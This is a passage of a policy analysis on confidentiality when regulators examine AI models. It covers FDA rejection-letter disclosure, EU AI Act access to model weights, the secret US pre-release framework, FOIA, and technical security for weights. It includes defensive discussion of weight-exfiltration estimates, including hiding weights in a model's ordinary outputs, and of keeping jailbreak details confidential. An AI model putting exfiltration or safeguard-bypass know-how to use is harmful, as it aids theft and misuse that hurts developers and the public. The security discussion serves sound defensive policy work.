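- July 10, 2026: 14 letters, after a pause that began in April. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* reported that the pause had followed a petition from an unnamed drug company.

The FDA's database held 458 complete response letters by August 13, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Complete Response Letters Dataset*. The disclosure policy has remained unsettled. On November 12, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported signs of another pause. But by December 2 the FDA had posted letters for two drugs it had rejected in November, according to *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026).

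One of the two was Summit Therapeutics' lung cancer drug ivonescimab. Summit announced that the FDA wanted stronger evidence that the drug extends patients' lives, and added that no approved treatment for the same patients had met that standard. Investors can now compare Summit's account with the FDA's letter. Debevoise's *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026) warns companies that shareholders who sue may cite any discrepancies.

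### Is it legal to publish the letters?

The main legal objection is based on section 314.430, the FDA's rule on keeping unapproved applications secret. Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Evolving Complete Response Letter Disclosure Practices* says the FDA has not explained how its new policy fits this rule. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, goes further. She asserts in RAPS's *Expert* that publishing letters about unapproved drugs violates the FDA's regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act.

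The objection is weaker when a company has announced that the FDA rejected its application, as Summit did, but the rule still limits what the agency may release before approval.

In *Complete Response Letters*, the page that introduces its database, the FDA cites FOIA and section 355(l) among its sources of authority for releasing the letters. Section 355(l) covers data from applications that companies have abandoned, but many companies that receive a rejection letter intend to fix the problems and apply again. It also concerns data that companies submit, whereas the FDA writes the letters itself. IntuitionLabs reports that the FDA planned to propose a rule in October 2026 to clarify its discretion to release the letters. Changing the regulation would be safer than relying on a disputed reading of it.

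Companies also object on practical grounds. Morgan Lewis notes that the FDA used to consult companies about redactions in complicated records, and that a company may have no real way to undo a mistaken release. According to Morrison, the petition's main procedural request was for notice before publication, so that companies could contest the redactions. The FDA could grant that request without abandoning the policy.

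Redaction also takes staff time. In 2010, an FDA task force recommended publishing the letters, but the agency did not. Scott Gottlieb, who later led the FDA and also decided against publication, said afterwards that the obstacle was the work of redacting them and "never industry objections".

### Does the FDA keep too much secret?

Some scholars think the FDA could release far more than rejection letters. In a 2024 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Daval and Kesselheim argued that the agency had "tied its own hands". Worst Pills, Best Pills' *The FDA and ‘Confidential Commercial Information’* (2024) summarises their case. FOIA lets agencies choose whether to release confidential business information, but in 1974 the FDA issued a rule committing itself to withhold all of it, even when disclosure would protect public health. The agency feared that its staff would otherwise break the Trade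 Secrets Act.

Daval and Kesselheim want the FDA to replace this rule with one that lists what it may disclose and when. The list could include detailed trial data and the reasons for drug shortages. They also suggest that the FDA work with the Justice Department to define the limits of the Trade Secrets Act.

Christopher Morten and Amy Kapczynski argued in a 2021 law review article that the FDA already has the legal power to share much of its clinical trial data, and that it could protect companies by restricting what recipients do with the data.

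The FDA could change its own rule, as the critics say, but under *Chrysler v. Brown* the new rule would also need authority from Congress. A court would have to decide whether the FDA's general powers over drugs provide that authority.

The usual argument against disclosure is that companies would invest less in research. Butler of the FDA writes that "the incentive to innovate vanishes" if the agency cannot protect trade secrets. He offers no evidence, and his examples are formulas and manufacturing processes, while the critics mainly want trial results. A better argument for keeping trial results secret is that a competitor could use a published report to win approval in a country that does not give the original company a period of exclusivity.

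Another reply is that companies would tell regulators less. As with banks, this concern applies mainly to information that companies volunteer, for example in meetings. Temkin warns that publishing rejection letters may hinder these discussions.

Europe provides a rough test of both replies. Companies have kept seeking approval there since the EMA began publishing clinical reports, so any harm has not been large enough to drive them away. But few companies would give up the European market over publication, and the comparison would miss drugs that were never developed and concerns that were never raised. The evidence that secrecy misleads people is more direct, because the 2015 study measured what companies left out, though not whether the omissions harmed patients or investors.

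### Publishing the reasons without the recipe

Drug regulators in the United States and Europe publish their judgement of a medicine, their reasons and, increasingly, the trial results, but they withhold the instructions for making it. This compromise works because what they publish is fairly easy to separate from those instructions. A reader can learn why the FDA doubted a cancer drug without learning how to manufacture it.

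Bank supervisors have a harder problem, because their judgement is often the most damaging information in the file. A report that calls a bank badly run could still alarm its depositors after the bank's trade secrets were redacted. Supervisors therefore rely more on delay, and publish their reasoning after a bank has failed or when the information is too old to matter.

An AI regulator could follow the example of drug regulators for most of its work. It could publish which tests it ran on a model, how the model performed and why it allowed or blocked the release, without disclosing any weights. It would need to keep some test results confidential, as bank supervisors do, because describing a working way around a model's safeguards would help people misuse the model. The regulator could announce that it had found a weakness but withhold the details until the developer had fixed it.

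## What confidentiality rules already apply when governments examine AI models?

The European Commission can order a developer to give it access to a model, under published rules. The US federal government mostly relies on developers to offer access before release, and it has refused to publish the terms.

### What the EU can demand

The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. *Article 92*, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, gives the Commission the power to evaluate these models. The Commission may do this to check whether a developer is obeying the Act, if the developer's documents have not settled the question, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. Its request for access must give the purpose, the reasons, a deadline and the fines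 for refusing.

Article 92 mentions source code but not model weights. The Commission added weights in an implementing regulation, a type of EU law that fills in the details of another. Under Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, it can ask for:

- access through an interface;
- internal access;
- source code;
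- model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model.

The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, or more. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and the developer must not impose constraints that seriously impede the evaluation. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

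The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the draft's broad access powers, among other provisions. But the *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) from CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, called for significant improvements, including better safeguards for the security and integrity of models.

A developer might also argue that the Commission went beyond the AI Act by adding weights, because an implementing regulation cannot extend the law it implements. The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 92 allows access through "further appropriate technical means and tools", of which source code is only one example.

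The Commission's power may not cover a model before its release. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Commission might therefore have to wait until release to examine a model that US officials had already tested.

### Does access mean a copy?

The regulation allows "access to model weights" but does not specify whether the Commission may take a copy. Each time the Commission demands access, it must set out the technical means and conditions in a formal decision. It could therefore order a review on the company's own systems in one case and require the company to hand over a copy in another.

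The AI Act allows authorities to request only what is strictly necessary, so a developer would have a good argument against handing over a copy of its model weights if the Commission could run the same tests on the developer's own servers. The regulation also lets the Commission set minimum speeds and capacity for its access, which suggests that the Commission expects to run some evaluations on developers' systems. But the Commission could insist on a copy if it showed that using those systems would seriously impede its work.

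The regulation has no special rules for storing or moving weights. Its article on sending information covers electronic signatures, computer viruses and, in exceptional cases, registered mail. The Commission may issue technical specifications for transfers, and would need detailed ones before accepting a file as valuable as a leading model's weights.

### Switching off the developer's logs

Article 2 also lets the Commission require a developer to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access to the model, but only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported that the draft would have let the Commission make developers "disable and remove" logging measures.

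The EU rule stops a developer from seeing the test questions and training its model to pass them. Banks want the opposite arrangement, in which regulators read sensitive documents on systems that record what the regulators view.

But logs also help catch intruders, and unusual logins exposed the OCC breach. If hackers stole a Commission evaluator's password, the developer's logs might provide the first warning. They could also help identify a dishonest evaluator who had copied the weights.

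The regulation does not require the Commission to replace the log it switches off with one of its own. If the Commission used this power fully, there might be no reliable record of who had opened the weights. Because the power is limited to the "extent necessary", a developer could argue for keeping some security records, especially those that reveal nothing about the tests.

### Outside experts

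The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can pick them from a standing list, choose members of the AI Act's scientific panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary procurement procedures.

Under Article 3 of the regulation, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and must look at contracts between the expert and AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. An expert who left a developer two years ago could therefore still qualify. Each expert must declare any interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

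The Commission must assess an expert's information security before appointing them. The expert must then maintain that security, keep sensitive information confidential and follow the same deletion rules as the Commission.

These conditions are less specific than the FDA's rules for contractors, which cover matters such as copying and subcontractors. The Commission could add similar terms to an expert's contract, but the regulation does not require it to.

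A developer can object to an expert only on the ground that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria, such as independence. To justify ending the appointment, the objection must "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert falls short. The Commission may also dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information. Dismissal would do little to help a developer whose weights had already leaked, and the regulation sets no criminal penalty for the expert.

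### Necessity, security and deletion

The main EU protection for weights is in the AI Act itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* reproduces the Act's confidentiality rules, which bind the Commission, national regulators and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must:

- protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code;
- request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risks and exercise their powers;
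- put adequate and effective cybersecurity measures in place;
- delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act does not name model weights, but they clearly count as confidential business information. Its duty of confidentiality has exceptions taken from the EU's trade secrets directive, which protects journalism and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

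The deletion rule goes further than US drug law. But if the Commission treated the weights as evidence, it could argue that it needed to keep them long after the evaluation ended. It has five years from an offence to impose a fine, and most steps in its investigation restart that period, up to a total of 10 years. Court cases can extend this further.

Article 78 only indirectly limits how authorities use information. They must request data for a purpose and delete it once they have achieved that purpose, but the article does not expressly prohibit them from using it for something else in the meantime. EU banking law is clearer because it lists the tasks for which supervisors may use confidential information. A developer could argue that the Commission may not use weights for anything beyond its legal powers, but an express ban on other uses would be safer.

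The rules also let authorities share confidential information. Article 78 does not restrict their rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, or anyone's duty to provide information under national criminal law. The Commission and EU governments may, where necessary, share confidential information with foreign regulators under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. They do not need the developer's consent, whereas the FDA usually needs a company's consent before sending its manufacturing secrets abroad.

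Article 78 gives some government bodies stronger protection. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are the providers of certain high-risk AI systems, the technical documentation must stay on their premises. Regulators can read it there or obtain a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may see either. EU legislators did not write a similar rule for the weights of commercial models.

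### Who can read the Commission's file?

If the Commission intends to fine a developer, it must let the developer see the evidence. The file may include other companies' secrets, such as a customer's complaint or a competitor's comments on how to test for a particular risk.

Article 8 of the regulation gives different people different levels of access to the case file. The developer receives the documents the Commission relies on in its preliminary findings, with other companies' secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the whole unredacted file, except for internal and certain other official papers. They must not show it to the developer, and may use it only for that case and related proceedings.

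These outside advisers cannot be the developer's employees. If one of them joins the developer or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the secret material. The Commission can also require them to view some or all of the documents at its offices.

In exceptional cases, the Commission may withhold a document even from these advisers, but only if it decides that the likely harm to the company that supplied the document outweighs its importance to the developer's defence. Another company's model weights would be a strong candidate for this exception.

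Article 9 lets the Commission require companies to identify their secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If a company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, the company has a week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure, but must wait at least another week before releasing anything.

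The main weakness of Article 9 is that it protects only information that the Commission obtains for proceedings that could lead to a fine, once it has formally opened them. The Commission can demand access to a model long before that. Article 78 still protects information from an ordinary evaluation, but the developer does not get Article 9's notice and waiting periods.

### What a developer can do

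A developer can ask the EU's General Court to cancel a decision ordering it to provide access. Filing the case does not suspend the order, so the developer would also have to ask the court to suspend it before the deadline passed. A developer that lost money because the Commission unlawfully revealed its secrets could sue for compensation, but would have to prove that the breach of EU law was sufficiently serious and directly caused the loss.

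Neither the regulation nor Article 78 requires the Commission to tell a developer that hackers may have taken its information. US bank supervisors, by contrast, have promised to warn affected banks. A developer needs such a warning quickly because others may already be running its stolen model.

### The American executive order

No US federal law specifically requires AI developers to open their models to a regulator. On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days (Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*).

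Developers could use the framework to:

- ask whether a model they are developing counts as a "covered frontier model", based on its ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

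The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that NIST, the federal standards agency, had already made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release.

The order requires "appropriate" protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The list is good because it covers dishonest staff as well as hackers, and because "use" suggests a limit on the purposes for which information may be used, which most of the banking and drug rules lack. But the order leaves the framework to define what each protection requires.

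| Question | EU rules | US executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Can the government hold a copy of the weights? | Not ruled out | Not ruled out, but a developer may refuse |
| Are there limits on use? | Only indirect ones | Promised, but the terms are secret |
| Must the government delete its copy? | Yes, when it no longer needs it | The order has no deletion rule |
| What can the developer do? | Challenge the decision in court or sue for damages | The order gives it no right to sue |

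A standard clause in the order denies anyone an enforceable right against the government. A developer could still rely on other laws, including the Trade Secrets Act, and might have a claim if it had signed a binding agreement with an agency. A developer should therefore get the protections written into a contract before it hands anything over.

### The NSA's role and the meaning of "voluntary"

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign intelligence and protects secret government computer systems. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting other officials and using classified tests of the models' cyber abilities. The NSA also helped design the framework.

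The NSA has cyberattack experts and is used to guarding secrets, but it also has its own reasons to want a model that is good at finding security holes. The "use" requirements would have to stop it from running a developer's model for intelligence work, and the public cannot check whether they do. The FDA rarely faces this conflict because it does not make drugs.

The order expressly does not authorise licensing or mandatory approval of new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order's scheme voluntary in form but notes that it creates significant government processes, including the NSA's tests and the review period.

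A developer may also worry about the consequences of declining. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the opening document in a lawsuit by a US nonprofit, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic 10 days after the order. The department's directive led Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. The department lifted the controls on June 30. A government with this power may not need a formal right of access, and a developer may have less room to bargain over confidentiality than the word "voluntary" suggests.

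### The unpublished framework

According to a report relayed by Data Privacy + Security Insider, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director showed a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies jointly proposed edits. On August 3, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. The official would not describe its contents but acknowledged that it was not classified.

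Protect Democracy requested the framework under FOIA on August 7 and sued four federal bodies on September 1. It argues that neither Congress nor the public has seen the rules by which the government is deciding who may use the most advanced models. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), its case page, supports rigorous testing of these models but objects to the secrecy. The group's complaint expressly leaves out the classified tests and thresholds.

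In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four types of record: the text of the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which AI companies join a related government clearinghouse for information about software weaknesses.

On October 30, the government refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government's index of what it had withheld lists 30 records, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

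| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government also said it could not reasonably separate and release any part of the 60 pages. It listed no terms for joining the clearinghouse. The draft order was the only record it identified on the legal authority for the scheme.

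### How strong are the government's reasons?

The Exemption 4 claim for the trusted partners' names looks the strongest. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and the government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists that developers submitted. Customer lists usually qualify for the exemption, although a company's participation in a government programme may be less sensitive than its place on a customer list.

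Exemption 1 covers records properly classified to protect national security. The government maintains that releasing the records could cause grave damage, but it will have to reconcile this with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. That statement does not decide the case, because classification rules have long let officials classify a record after someone requests it, subject to extra conditions.

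The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3. That law protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, but it may not cover a framework written largely by officials. The law is also temporary. It lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025 and has since needed repeated extensions. A permanent secrecy rule would give developers more certainty.

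Exemption 5 covers internal government discussions and legal advice. The draft order fits this description well, but the framework fits less easily because courts do not usually let an agency use the privilege for internal debate to hide a policy it has adopted. Officials also shared a draft with three companies, which makes the document harder to describe as internal. The government has claimed a separate privilege for communications with the president, which could be harder for Protect Democracy to overcome.

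Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on these claims by November 6. Even if the government wins, it can choose how much to publish. Bank supervisors and the FDA keep companies' files secret but publish the rules for handling them. Publishing the framework's rules on storage, use and deletion would not reveal a developer's weights or the NSA's tests. It would also help smaller developers, which may not have seen the draft, decide whether to take part.

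### State laws and bills in Congress

The two main state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027), deal mainly with safety plans and incident reports. Neither requires developers to hand over their weights, so the question of how long the state may keep a copy does not arise. The reports may still contain other secrets.

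California's law exempts three kinds of document from the state's public records law: reports of serious safety incidents, developers' assessments of risks from using their own models internally, and whistleblower reports. State officials may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. That requirement does not limit what the recipient does with the report. The law also sets no rule for deleting these reports and gives developers no special remedy if their reports leak.

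A developer can remove trade secrets from the safety plan it publishes. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This resembles in-place review because the document stays with the company but still exists if investigators need it.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have let state officials see a developer's safety plan with almost no redactions. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law and put a new AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state regulator that fined Goldman Sachs. The department's staff are used to handling confidential information, but the secrecy rules for bank examinations do not cover AI developers just because the same department oversees both.

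The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy and to provide material on request, which could include source code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

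The bill would therefore give a US agency much the same access to weights as the Commission has, and could give it custody of them. FOIA and the Trade Secrets Act would apply to the department's copy, but they mainly deal with disclosure. They would not require the department to delete the weights, nor would they prevent it from using them for other government work.

### The federal task force

The White House may change its approach again. In early October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on October 15 (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

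The charter gave the task force 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. But its leaders agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

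The task force also plans a system for developers to report problems to the government. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is in charge of building it. The system should give early warning of security breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The task force's leaders have already told AI companies that they will not tolerate late reports.

These reports could be almost as sensitive as the weights, because a collection of them could describe working jailbreaks for several developers' models. Intelligence and defence officials lead the task force, so developers will want to know whether recipients may also use the reports to break into other countries' AI systems.

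## Which safeguards would protect model weights, and does a regulator need its own copy?

Most of the law on bank and drug secrets protects documents. Model weights are also stored as files, but they differ from a bank's papers or a drug company's recipe in ways that change which protections work.

A stolen loan file describes a bank at one moment and soon goes out of date. Someone who steals a model's weights has a working product and could run it the same day on suitable computers, without a factory or ingredients. Nobody can recall the weights once other people have copied them.

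US bank supervisors may now accept redacted or summarised versions of highly sensitive documents, as ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. Neither option would suit model weights, because a model with half its numbers redacted does not work and an examiner cannot run tests on a summary.

### How long it takes to steal a terabyte

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second would move it in about 13 minutes.

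A thief with months of access could use a much slower connection. The hackers who read the OCC's email had access for about 20 months. To take 1 terabyte in that time, they would have needed to copy about 19 kilobytes a second, less than three times the top speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. A busy agency could easily miss such light traffic.

A thief needs nearly all of a model's weight file, whereas a single stolen email can do serious damage. Limiting how fast data can leave a building therefore protects weights much better than documents. If a regulator capped outgoing traffic at 3 kilobytes a second, stealing 1 terabyte would take more than 10 years. The cap would still let out about 500 words a second, which is enough for test results. A thief could shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, so the cap would need a safety margin.

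Developers cannot set such a low limit on the servers that answer their customers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider a 1-terabyte model whose servers send out 1,000 gigabytes a day. Hackers who controlled the servers could extract the whole model in about a day by altering the choice of words in ordinary answers to hide the weights in them.

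The researchers' defence checks answers on a separate server and flags words that the real model would have been unlikely to produce. They estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a 1-terabyte model to more than 200 days, a figure extrapolated from tests on much smaller models. They add that a model stolen over months or years may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it.

### What strong security would require

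*Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security company Irregular, describes a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that identified 38 ways to attack model weights and defined five levels of security. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders. Level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, such as the intelligence agencies of major powers.

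Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have drafted requirements for level 5. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Under their draft:

- the weights stay in a "weight enclave", a small group of computers in a single building, on a network with no outside connection;
- hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, so the limit holds even if hackers control the software;
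- the enclave runs only code that the organisation has tested and signed;
- staff cannot bring wireless devices into secure areas, and nobody works there alone.

The last requirement matters because a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and a network limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with it. Allison Aytes copied banks' living wills to portable drives on her last day at the FDIC.

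The group behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, but acknowledges that current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections.

Governments have some advantages in protecting model weights. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff thoroughly enough without official help, and they note that government bodies can use encryption equipment certified to a higher standard. But these advantages belong mainly to defence and intelligence agencies. A civilian regulator would have to build or borrow a secure facility, and might use it for only a few weeks a year.

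A second copy also undermines the basic security rule that only people who need access should have it, and only for as long as they need it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as the first line of defence. A regulator with a copy adds its own examiners, system administrators and contractors to the people with access. If it held copies from several developers, it would also be a more attractive target than any one of them.

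### Ownership, sharing and purpose

The legal safeguards in banking and drug regulation mostly restrain people who obey the law, while technical security is mainly meant to stop those who don't. Each of these legal safeguards also depends on assumptions that may not hold for model weights.

Bank supervisors claim to own their examination reports. This makes sense because the supervisor wrote them, and it works because banks want to stay on good terms with their supervisor. Neither reason applies to model weights, since the developer made them and a thief would not care who owned them. Government ownership could also cause harm, because officials could argue that they were free to run a model they owned. Drug law is a better guide, since the company keeps ownership of what it files. A law on weights should also let the developer demand the return of the copy it submitted, which the FDA's rules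 do not allow.

Bans on onward sharing need to be stricter for weights than for documents, because every recipient would hold the complete product and have its own security weaknesses. Most would need only the test results, and the rest could visit the regulator, as foreign scientists visit the FDA.

A purpose limit is easier to enforce for weights than for documents, because running a large model takes a lot of hardware, which can log each use. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding a 1-terabyte model would take at least 13 of them.

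An agency holding a model would also be more tempted to use it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments need direct control of model weights, so that suppliers can't withdraw the model and officials can retrain it on classified data. It recommends open-weight models for this, but an agency that already held a closed model for testing could meet much of the same need by keeping it.

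If the agency ran the model on an isolated network, it would control the only logs. A rule limiting what the agency could use the model for would then need an outside check, such as an inspector general with the right to read the logs at any time.

### Penalties, compensation and warnings

Prosecutors can identify and arrest officials and contractors, so criminal penalties can deter them, especially if a new offence closes the gaps in section 301(j) and section 641. Such penalties have little effect on hackers working for a foreign government.

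Compensation can repair only the developer's financial loss, and would not help someone whom criminals had attacked using a stolen model. A theft by hackers would also be a poor basis for a claim under *Monsanto*, because the government would not have chosen to take or disclose anything.

A breach notice is useful when the victim can still act on it. A bank that learns of a stolen network diagram can close the weak points it shows. A developer cannot change a stolen file, and the thief might have finished copying it days before the end of a 72-hour notice period. The developer could still do some useful things:

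- tell other companies and the government what the thief can now do;
- search for copies of the model online and ask hosting companies to remove them;
- use its own copy to find security holes that the thief might exploit, and help to fix them.

All of these work better with an early start, so the warning should not wait until the regulator knows what the hackers took.

### When should secrecy end?

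EU courts presume that business secrets lose their protection after five years, and the OCC has proposed to open its records after 25 years. Both time limits are based on the assumption that information becomes less sensitive with age.

The commercial value of weights may fade faster than this, because developers release better models every few months. But a model's danger depends on what it can do and how well people can defend against it. A model that could help design a biological weapon would still be dangerous after five years. If equally capable models were free to download, keeping the weights secret would protect little, even for a model only a year old.

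A fixed date is therefore a poor test. A law could instead base the test on whether the public can already get a model with similar abilities. In most cases the regulator should delete its copy after testing. Historians and auditors who want to check the regulator's work would need its test results and reasoning far more than the weights.

### Would weights be an agency record?

A copy of the weights on the regulator's own computers would probably count as an agency record under FOIA, because the regulator would have obtained it for official work.

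A developer might try to avoid this by lending the weights under a restrictive licence. Lower courts have accepted similar arguments about commercial databases and software:

- In US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Tax Analysts v. US Dept. of Justice* (1996), the Justice Department had a legal database from a private publisher. The contract restricted who could use the data and barred the department from transferring it. The court held that the department possessed the data but did not control it.
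- US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Gilmore v. US Dept. of Energy* (1998) concerned video-conferencing software that the department could use only for government purposes. The court found that the department lacked enough control to make it an agency record.
- US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2024) dealt with a legal library on computers in immigration detention centres. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted a copy. The court ruled for the government, after finding that the licence restricted what the immigration agency could do with the library.

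A licence for model weights could similarly prohibit copying, transfer and any use except testing. But the judge in the 2024 case also noted that the agency's staff did not use the library to make decisions. An AI regulator would test a model in order to make a decision, and a court might consider this more important than the licence. A developer should ask for a licence, but should not depend on it to protect the weights from disclosure under FOIA.

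The weights are better protected from disclosure under FOIA if examiners only view them. FOIA Wiki explains that an agency "obtains" a record if it physically possesses it. An examiner who runs tests on the developer's servers and leaves without a copy has not obtained the weights in this sense.

An agency can still control records that are held elsewhere. The Department of Justice's *Treatment of Agency Records Maintained For an Agency By a Government Contractor* describes a case in which data tapes kept off agency property counted as agency records because the agency supervised and controlled them extensively. By contrast, a court held that the Small Business Administration did not have to produce a former employee's phone records from Verizon, whose record-keeping the agency did not supervise.

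An ordinary inspection looks more like the Verizon case. The risk would rise if a regulator took over part of a developer's data centre and decided who could enter and which programs could run.

### Which exemption would fit?

Exemption 8 would not protect model weights unless Congress declared AI developers to be financial institutions, as it did for firms that the SEC supervises. The exemption is so broad that this change would also let the regulator withhold its test results and its letters to developers, which the public has good reason to see.

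Exemption 4 probably covers weights. They are commercial, because the developer sells access to the model, and they come from a company that keeps them private. The government would have little trouble showing that release would cause harm and that it could not usefully release only part of them. The Trade Secrets Act would then normally bar officials from choosing to release them.

Exemption 4 is less certain to protect weights in two situations. If examiners retrain a model to see whether harmful abilities return, the government will have produced some of the weights itself, and the exemption does not cover information that the government generates. A court would probably still protect the altered model, since most of it came from the developer. Protection is also uncertain if a developer closes without a buyer, because nobody would then have a commercial interest for the model's release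 to harm, even though the model might be as dangerous as ever.

A statute that qualifies under Exemption 3 would deal with both. Besides citing the exemption, it would have to be explicit. A Justice Department guide explains that courts look for an intention to prevent disclosure in the actual words of the statute, and an agency's interpretation cannot supply it. Congress could use wording like this:

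> No agency may disclose under section 552 of title 5, United States Code, any model weights that it obtains under this Act, or any copy or modified version of them. This section is a statute described in section 552(b)(3) of that title.

The opening sentence leaves officials no choice, names the type of information, and covers retrained and compressed versions. The clause doesn't cover test results or the regulator's rules for handling weights, so FOIA would still apply to those. It also wouldn't address misuse inside the government, so the Act would need separate provisions on permitted uses, deletion and penalties.

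### A custodian modelled on the drug master file

The drug master file suggests an alternative to custody and in-place review. It lets a tablet maker rely on a supplier's process that the FDA can review but the tablet maker never sees. In an AI version, an independent custodian could hold the weights and review them, and the regulator could rely on that review without seeing the weights.

The developer would deposit the weights with the custodian, together with a letter naming the regulator, the model version and the kinds of test allowed. The regulator would send its tests to the custodian, which would run them and report the results without giving the regulator the weights or showing the developer the questions.

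Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary of this kind. They warn that this may be politically difficult, because developers would have to give up some control, and that the intermediary would have to be trustworthy and unbiased. The intermediary would still hold an extra copy of the weights, and would attract thieves if it served several developers. It should not be a contractor that stores records for the regulator, because under FOIA those still count as the agency's records.

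A secure enclave could do part of the custodian's job. It is a part of a computer protected by special hardware, so that even the computer's owner cannot read its contents. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software. They put a model and AISI's biology questions into an enclave together. The test took less than two hours and kept the weights hidden from AISI and the questions hidden from Anthropic.

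The method is still at an early stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the partners had tried it only on small systems not in commercial use. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the trial ran only a standard set of questions and required Anthropic to reveal the model's architecture. It therefore did not show that an examiner could use the method to study a leading model's internal states or retrain it.

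| | Custody | In-place review | Independent custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra copies of the weights | At least one, with the regulator | None | At least one, with the custodian |
| Who can see the tests | The regulator | The developer too, unless it switches off its logs or uses an enclave | The regulator and the custodian |
| Risk of other government uses | High without an independent check | Low | Low if the custodian refuses them |
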